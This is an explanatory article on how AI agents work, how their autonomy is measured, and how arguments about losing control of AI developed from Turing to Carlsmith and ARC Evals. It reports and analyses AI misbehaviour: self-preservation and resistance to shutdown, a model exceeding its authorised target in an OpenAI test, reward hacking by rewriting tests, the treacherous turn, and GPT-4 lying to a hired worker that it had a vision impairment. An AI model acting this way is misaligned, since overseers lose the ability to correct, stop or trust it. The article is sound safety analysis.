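# Early warning signs of loss of control over AI agents, and how the concern about autonomy developed

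## AI agents, autonomy and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents now write software, fill in forms, update customer records and search the internet, and their users may be doing something else in the meantime. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, stop or correct an AI system, though researchers draw its boundaries differently. Writers have worried about it since the 1950s, long before such agents existed. Now that people can observe real agents, they can ask the more practical question of what they would notice first if their control started to weaken.

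### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to an ordinary computer program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, any rules, and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces its next output, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or a limit on time or cost is reached. The agent's memory is mostly a running record of earlier steps, sometimes with notes in files that it can reread later.

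An AI model acts on a computer only through its scaffold, the code that runs the agent, and people can write limits into that code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* builds on this with a method for scoring an agent's autonomy from the code, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. The code shows what an agent could do, but someone has to watch it run to find out how it will behave within those limits.

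### One task from request to result

Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets customers use the same discount code twice. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

1. The developer types the request and starts the agent in the folder that holds the shop's code. This is the cheapest moment to set limits: which files the agent may change, whether it may use the internet, which commands need approval.
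2. The agent searches the code, reads four files and writes a short plan. The developer can correct the plan, or wave it through.
3. The agent edits the checkout file. Depending on the settings, the scaffold either pauses for approval or makes the change at once and logs it.
4. It runs the shop's automated tests, and two fail. It reads the error messages, changes the code and tries again, perhaps a dozen times. Nobody has to be at the desk for this, though the developer can interrupt at any moment.
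5. One test needs a database. If the agent has to ask for access, the developer can refuse, or offer a copy with no real customers in it. If the agent already has access, no question appears.
6. The tests pass and the agent writes a summary. The developer can read every changed line, or only the summary.
7. The developer puts the new code on the live site. From here on the only remedy is to undo the change, which works well for code and badly for deleted records or emails already sent.

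Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. This developer had seven chances to do so. A complete log doesn't help someone who can't follow it, and even a perfect understanding of step 5 is of little use if it takes until the next morning.

People step in less as agents improve. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, examined how the company's own staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correcting, which the higher success rate supports, but interventions would also fall if people had stopped checking its work.

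### What autonomy consists of

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without human direction, in terms of how long it runs, how widely it can act and how freely it can choose its methods. These three dimensions vary independently. A program that backs up a server every night can run unattended for years but has no choice of method. A coding agent restricted to a single folder has a narrow range of action but may be free to choose how it solves a problem. An agent that can pay invoices has a wide and consequential range of action, even if each run lasts ten seconds and follows a fixed script.

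Freedom over means is the hardest of these to see from outside. The developer in the example specified an outcome but not how to reach it, so the agent set its own subgoals of finding the file, getting the tests running and obtaining a database. Most such subgoals are harmless, and having the agent work them out is the reason to use one. Problems arise when a subgoal requires something that the developer would have refused but never thought to forbid.

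"Autonomy" can also refer either to how independently an agent could work or to how independently people let it work. Anthropic found in its study that agents could handle much more autonomy than people allowed them, and called this gap a "deployment overhang". If that is right, people could quickly give agents much more autonomy by changing their settings and habits, without any new model.

### How long a task agents can complete

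The best-known measure of what AI agents can handle is the time horizon used by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. They then run each agent six times on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes humans.

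Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve out. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects how able the agent is and β how steeply its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Anyone who wants 80% reliability must set the left side to ln 4, about 1.39, which divides the horizon by 2^(1.39/β). With a β of 0.6, for instance, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one. Measured gaps are of that kind: *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts 80% horizons at several times shorter.

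Time horizons have grown very fast. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used much longer ones. The newest figure is about one human working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

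The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single point on it. In the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra's twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

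A bigger doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI to calculate horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from staff giving AI tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses, but a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely. METR's figures should not be read as the length of job one can safely delegate.

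METR states explicitly that the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so it does not measure how long an agent runs unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. An agent can also work for hours without succeeding. If an agent with a 16-minute horizon on messy real work is left alone overnight with wide permissions, it may take many actions, none of which anyone asked for.

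### Training, shortcuts and written reasoning

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. It works best where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

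Reward hacking is scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. In the discount example, an agent could make the failing tests pass by rewriting them instead of fixing the bug. METR has to check its own data for this, because some of the apparent rise in ability could otherwise be a rise in cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the scores.

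Current models usually write out their reasoning before acting, and reviewers can read this "chain of thought" or have another program check it. The text may leave out things that influenced the action, so a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. But models do depend on it for hard problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without allowing written reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded only half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That time horizon has doubled roughly once a year, far more slowly than the one METR measures. So for now, an agent doing work that would take a person hours has to write out much of its reasoning in a form people can read.

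### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether an agent does something harmful depends on its capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its opportunity (what its access and permissions let it do). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar division. They treat capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to the AI system, and its deployment setting, access to resources and permissions as extrinsic. Their practical advice concentrates on the extrinsic factors, because researchers still understand the intrinsic ones poorly, while anyone can restrict permissions today.

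An OpenAI test illustrates why capability, propensity and opportunity should be distinguished. It measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the more capable model, scoring 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, so inability can hardly explain its lower propensity on this test. Opportunity depended on how OpenAI set up the test. If only the authorised target had been within reach, Sol would also have scored zero, and the test would not have measured its propensity.

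The zero result is good news, but limited, because it comes from the developer's own test of one type of situation. A model that behaves well in that test can still behave badly in situations the developer did not think to test.

### Where agents run

In public deployment, customers use a released model with the developer's safeguards switched on. This happens on a large scale; Anthropic based one analysis of Claude Code on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Each user sees only their own sessions, and few have the time or training to investigate an odd one.

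Internal use means the developer's own staff using models for their work, sometimes before release and often close to valuable assets such as the company's code and the computers that train its next model. In a test, the developer or an outside body sets tasks to learn what a model can or will do. Tests often take place well before release. METR (2026), for example, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released it. Testers may also remove safeguards to learn what the model does without them, as OpenAI did with Sol. If the scaffold has a working internet connection, an action taken during a test can reach a real organisation's computers.

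Most of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests and internal use, but this does not show that public deployment is safer. Developers log their own tests in detail and employ people to read the logs, so an agent that oversteps there is much more likely to appear in a published account than one that does the same thing on a customer's laptop. The conditions also differ, so Sol's 48% is not an estimate of what its customers would have encountered with the safeguards on.

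## The early argument that autonomous machines could escape human direction

Between 1951 and 2016, a few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists worked out how a machine could escape human control without malice or malfunction. They had no AI agents like today's to observe, so they considered what a machine with a goal and enough ability would have reason to do. Their conclusions still influence which behaviours researchers watch for.

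### Turing on the radio

The idea that machines could escape human control is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and recommended destroying every machine. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the idea in 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. He thought learning machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

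In another broadcast that year, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though humanity would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He did not explain why a machine would take control or say whether the off switch would work, and most of the later argument is about those two questions.

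### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the first detailed account of how an off switch could fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the view that a machine must stay under its makers' control because they made it. He granted that people can probably understand anything a machine does eventually, but machines work faster than people, so the understanding may come long after the machine has finished. A working off switch may then be useless, just as working brakes don't help a driver who reacts too slowly.

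Wiener saw control as a loop in which people watch, judge and adjust, with the power to stop a machine being only part of it. He drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but patients fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. People who can switch off a machine but lack timely information are in a similar position, because they don't know when to do it.

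Speed is harmful mainly because people describe their purposes badly to machines. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another example, a machine that learned to fight from war games wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when people can't interfere in time, they had better check beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

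Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Wiener's evidence that machines already escaped their makers' full control was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel was almost certainly that programmer, since *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) includes a photograph of him playing "Samuel Checkers" on an IBM computer in 1959.

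Samuel replied that a machine "does not possess a will" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer wrote. Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late views as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified.

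Samuel was right about the checkers program. A machine can beat a person at a board game and still be under human control, and the programmer could have switched this one off in the middle of any game. But the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will of its own. It does so while pursuing a purpose that came from him, just as Samuel insisted. The twenty quiet years after 1960 don't settle much either, because computers had mainly stored and processed information and the automatic factory was still not fully realised, as Samuel noted in his 1981 review.

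Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. If a machine can derive intermediate aims from the one its programmer gave it, some may be aims the programmer would never have approved.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the possibility that machines would improve themselves. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

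That reasoning shows that improvement could continue without people, but not how fast. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years. If each takes 10% longer because the easy improvements are gone, the process keeps slowing down. Good's definition doesn't determine which would happen.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many writers leave out the proviso. As Gizmodo pointed out, they also tend to leave out Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good did not oppose building it, but his proviso is awkward because people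 would get their instructions for controlling the machine from the machine itself, and would already need to know that they could trust it.

By 1970 Good no longer believed that an off switch would keep machines under human control. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, a machine recommends the appointment of its own operators, suggests paying them well, and later replaces them with robots. In the early steps, it gains control through advice that looks reasonable, without overpowering anyone. Each time people follow that advice, the off switch is a little less likely to be in the hands of someone who would use it. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

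### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that much of a machine's motivation would be the same whatever goal its designers gave it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess robot. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so being unplugged is about the worst thing that can happen by the robot's own measure, and it would act to prevent it. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and take resources for the sake of chess.

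In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. He listed preserving themselves, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but people with all sorts of aims file one because not filing would interfere with those aims. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public.

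Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will pursue some goal consistently, choosing the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. The goal could be almost anything, because intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. For almost any goal, an agent does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources.
4. A capable agent will recognise this and act on it, even against people's wishes.

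It follows that such a system will resist being switched off or corrected unless its designers have managed to prevent it.

Omohundro took the premise that agents will have consistent goals from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel and never ending up better off. An agent that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. If it removed them all, it would behave as though maximising a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function. The best objection comes from Bostrom himself: an agent that nobody is trying to exploit loses very little by being inconsistent, and removing inconsistencies takes effort. Many AI systems also take up whatever task a user types in and then drop it. One reply is that the argument doesn't need perfect consistency.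 A system that keeps working through obstacles to finish a long task behaves like an agent with a goal for as long as the task lasts, and customers pay for systems that do this. This reply seems right for goals that last as long as a task, but it gives much less support to the idea of a goal that persists across tasks, which the more dramatic scenarios require.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers would object that a really intelligent being would discover what is good and be moved by it, but by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Bostrom accepts that the thesis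 is only about what is possible. It doesn't show which goals are likely, since companies choose what to train their systems for. He adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. Language models make that doubtful because they learn from human writing, though a model that can describe human values well might not act on them.

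The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. A serious objection is that someone who knows nothing about a machine's goal has no reason to expect it to try to keep running. A machine whose goal is to use no electricity should switch itself off at once, and for every goal that running longer helps, one can invent another that it hinders. The natural answer is that people don't choose machines' goals at random. They build machines to get things done, and nearly everything worth paying for is easier for a machine that is running and has access to what it needs.

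Some steps on Bostrom's list are less certain than others. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy, so he considered preserving its goals more fundamental than survival. But an agent might also change its goals to make a promise credible. Resources may not be worth gathering for an agent without advanced technology. Still, even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking did not require giving up anything it valued.

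An agent with a reason to resist people may still not act on it, because cooperation is often the easiest way to achieve its goal, and designers can penalise deception or tampering with the off switch. Bostrom argued that the agent would cooperate only while doing so served its goal. If an agent built to calculate decimals of pi could produce more of them by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that penalties give the agent a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalty's wording misses. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

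The surviving argument is conditional. A system has more reason to avoid correction the longer its goals last and the better it understands its own position. The argument does not establish how likely trouble is, or at what level of ability it would start.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the treacherous turn, the scenario that has worried people most. If a system has the wrong goal and its makers can still correct it, its best course is to behave as they wish. As Soares and colleagues summarise the idea, the system pursues the intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and after that it may pursue its own. Its goal is the same as before, but good behaviour no longer helps achieve it. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) had already used the idea. As lukeprog recounts, a computer program in the novel fakes its own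 death so that it can gather strength in secret.

To deceive people in this way, a machine needs a goal that reaches well beyond its current task. It must also understand that people would correct it if they knew, expect to be stronger later, and be able to keep up the act until then. A system is unlikely to acquire all of that at once. One with the motive but poor judgement would act too early or hide its intentions badly, and its makers would find out. This is only partly reassuring, because makers who train away every clumsy attempt they catch may end up with a system that has either stopped trying or learned to avoid detection, and they could not tell which from its good behaviour.

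### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

If capable agents have reason to resist correction, one response is to design agents that don't. Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such an agent corrigible and set at least four requirements for it. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

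They then tried to write a utility function for a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious method is to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. But it is hard to choose the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance that the programmers press the button is one half. The agent can expect 7. If it can deceive the programmers so that they never press the button, at a loss of 1, it gets 9, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent can expect 15 by leaving things alone and 20 by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful on purpose to make them press it.

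The shutdown reward must therefore leave the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues examined a technique in which a correction term continually adjusts this reward to match what the agent would otherwise expect to gain. The agent then shuts down on command and will not give up any reward to influence the button, but the technique has two faults.

An indifferent agent won't give up anything to keep the stop button working. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey a stop command.

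The other fault is that the correction term can give the agent a reason to trigger its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected gain is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected gain without a press is 10, and the correction term gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore counts on 10 however the coin lands.

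Soares and colleagues found no function that met all their requirements, and called the problem wide open. Their model is simple, but the result shows that "let people turn it off" is hard to express as something for an agent to maximise. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the machine shutdown as its goal. If it learned how to escape human control, it would turn itself off, which would alert people to its dangerous abilities. The main difficulty is again that the agent might misbehave to get its button pressed, though the paper argues that this is less serious for its proposal.

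### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), modeling a machine that aims to serve a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The machine learns something about those preferences when the person tries to switch it off, which gives it a reason not to disable the switch.

Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

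- It can act at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. A person who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by deferring, and this requires no special reward for shutting down. The extra 4 is the value of the person's knowledge.

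But the person may make mistakes. If they err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. Above that error rate, the machine serves the person better by ignoring the switch. Delay may also reduce the value of deferring. If it does so by 1, deferring is better than acting at once only when e is below 0.3.

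The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better by 10(1 − p − e). The machine should defer only as long as the person's error rate, e, is lower than its own, 1 − p. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it does better by acting than by deferring to a supervisor with an error rate above 5%. The speed Wiener described makes this worse, because people who have to judge a fast machine's proposals in a hurry will make more mistakes.

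A confident machine may also be wrong, and an objection that Soares and colleagues had raised a year earlier applies here. A machine that is unsure of people's preferences still learns them by a rule that people write. Its uncertainty makes it willing to learn whatever the rule counts as relevant, but does not protect people from a mistake in the rule. For example, people might tell the machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, thinking that they can always voice their displeasure if it misbehaves. The machine might study with an open mind whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

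### What people would see beforehand

These writers disagreed about what people would notice first. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged, breaks into other machines and takes resources, and he did not suggest that it would hide any of this. On that view, people should see attempts to stay running, to block changes, and to gain access or computing power that the task doesn't require. The definition of corrigibility adds less visible signs, such as misleading the programmers or leaving a broken safety measure unreported. Soares and colleagues also warned that a simple program shuts down on command because it cannot consider any alternative, so its obedience is almost no evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

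The off-switch game predicts that machines that defer because they are unsure will defer less as they become more confident, and less to supervisors who often make mistakes.

Wiener would have looked for warning signs in the people. The bottle factory runs the same way on its last day as on its first, and the only warning is in a warehouse that nobody has checked. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". The sign to look for would be a growing delay between what machines do and people's understanding of it. Good's well-paid operators are a similar case, since each appointment would look sensible when it was made.

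The treacherous turn implies that people would not see the intentions of a system able to hide them. Bostrom also thought that people would be unable to predict a superintelligence's particular actions, even if they could predict its intermediate aims.

Open resistance and perfect behaviour both fit the theory, but researchers can still test it by looking at the order of events. A system should have some reason to resist correction before it has the skill to hide its resistance, so clumsy attempts should come before competent ones. If systems grew steadily more capable and none ever tried to resist while they were still bad at hiding it, that would count against the theory.

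## How the concern changed from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the argument that machines could escape human control was still mainly about superintelligence. Most machine learning researchers worked on systems that played games or labelled photographs, and they saw little value in the argument. Over the next ten years, several writers described ways of losing control that did not require a system to be vastly cleverer than people or, in some accounts, to resist anyone. The warning signs people look for depend on which kind of failure they expect.

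### From superintelligence to faulty design

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that nobody needs superintelligence to discuss AI accidents, and that bringing it in can make the discussion needlessly speculative. By an accident they meant that a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as their example:

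- The designer gives the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a side effect), or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- The objective is right, but checking it is expensive. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- The objective is right, but the learning goes badly. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or takes habits from an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

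Bostrom's machine resists people because it understands that they threaten its goal, but the cleaning robot needs no such understanding. The robot is more like Wiener's bottle factory, though by 2016 researchers could build small versions of the problem and experiment on them.

The paper kept one link with instrumental convergence. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that the robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water. Penalising this requires a measure of the agent's influence. They considered "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, which roughly captures how many different outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices, so it counts for log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If somebody records everything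 an agent does, the agent scores the maximum while changing almost nothing. Anyone watching for agents that gain power faces the same difficulty, because it is easier to count an agent's options than to judge how much effect those options could have.

The paper also said that growing autonomy makes accidents worse. A system that only makes recommendations can do only limited harm, but one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee.

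This reframing gave researchers problems they could work on, but it treated every fault as a flaw in the technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the categories with real cases and looked for aspects of the failures that such frameworks handle badly. Researchers who start from the objective function can easily overlook who deployed a system and who was supposed to be watching it.

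### Slow failure and sudden failure

Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, wrote about AI catastrophe again in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He thought catastrophe probably wouldn't come from a malicious AI system taking its makers by surprise, and described two other ways it could happen.

In the slow failure, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly. For example, a police force can quickly measure a drop in reported crime but not whether it has prevented crime, because discouraging complaints also reduces reports. At first people notice when a measure no longer reflects what they wanted, and fix it. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes themselves, so they hand that job to other systems, which also pursue measurable goals. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society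 goes. This can happen without any system resisting people, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The sudden failure could arise because training searches over huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes would score well too, since systems that perform well get used more widely. Bostrom's critics could ask why anyone would give a machine a dangerous goal, and Christiano's answer is that nobody has to, because training might select one by accident. He said he didn't know how often this would happen. Training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

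If such systems did spread, they would behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano expected this collective failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems would fail and the disruption would cause others to fail. Before that, there might be smaller incidents, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he added that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

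The slow failure Christiano described is less useful as a guide to evidence than the other half of his account. He conceded that in the short term it would look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar problems, and that people really would be getting richer, so it is hard to name an observation that would count against it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into a chain that readers could dispute link by link. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether all of the following would be true by 2070:

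1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
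4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He gave the first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Their product is about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have put the chance that the last three all hold, given the first three, at roughly a quarter. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

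Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on these numbers. People are reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. The estimate could also be too low because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. It could be too high because most of the people with whom he discussed the subject were already worried about it. The breakdown is more useful than the total because someone who dismisses the argument has to say which premise is false.

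His version assumes much less than Bostrom's. It does not require a sudden jump in ability, a single dominant system or an agent that maximises a utility function. It also gives human decisions a much larger role. Nobody will deploy a system that is obviously useless or disobedient, so the dangerous case is a system that performs very well in testing. A company may release it for profit, or because it expects a competitor to release something similar first.

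Carlsmith also discussed warning shots. Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when they will be caught, so if power-seeking is a real problem, people should see early agents lying, breaking out of closed environments or gaining unauthorized access. He wanted such incidents to come early, while there was time to learn from them, but gave several reasons why they might not be enough. As in the treacherous turn, penalties for lying may only teach a system to avoid detection, and the drop in incidents would look like progress. Some companies will also carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and Carlsmith observed that climate change was still getting worse more than thirty years after a scientific consensus began to form.

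In a footnote, he gave a reason to doubt that clumsy resistance would come before skilled resistance. Much the same understanding may let an agent see both why power is useful and why it should avoid getting caught. If so, the clumsy period could be very short or might not happen.

### From argument to tests and official documents

In 2023 people began to test for some of this. ARC Evals, now METR, was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals connected the model to a simple scaffold that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC Evals wanted to find out whether such a program, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one exercise, a worker the model was trying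 to hire asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. Later that year ARC Evals tested four agents on twelve tasks related to autonomous replication, and they completed only the easiest.

Those results describe agents that are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. ARC Evals tested what a model could do when told to try, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had asked what a machine would have reason to do. A developer can run that test before release, but it doesn't measure propensity. A model that fails is safe for now because it lacks the skill, and one that passes might never do such a thing unprompted.

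Governments began warning about control at about the same time. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration set no threshold at which anyone would have to act. Companies went further in their written policies. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published one in December. Each tied stronger safeguards to specified abilities, including the ability to act autonomously.

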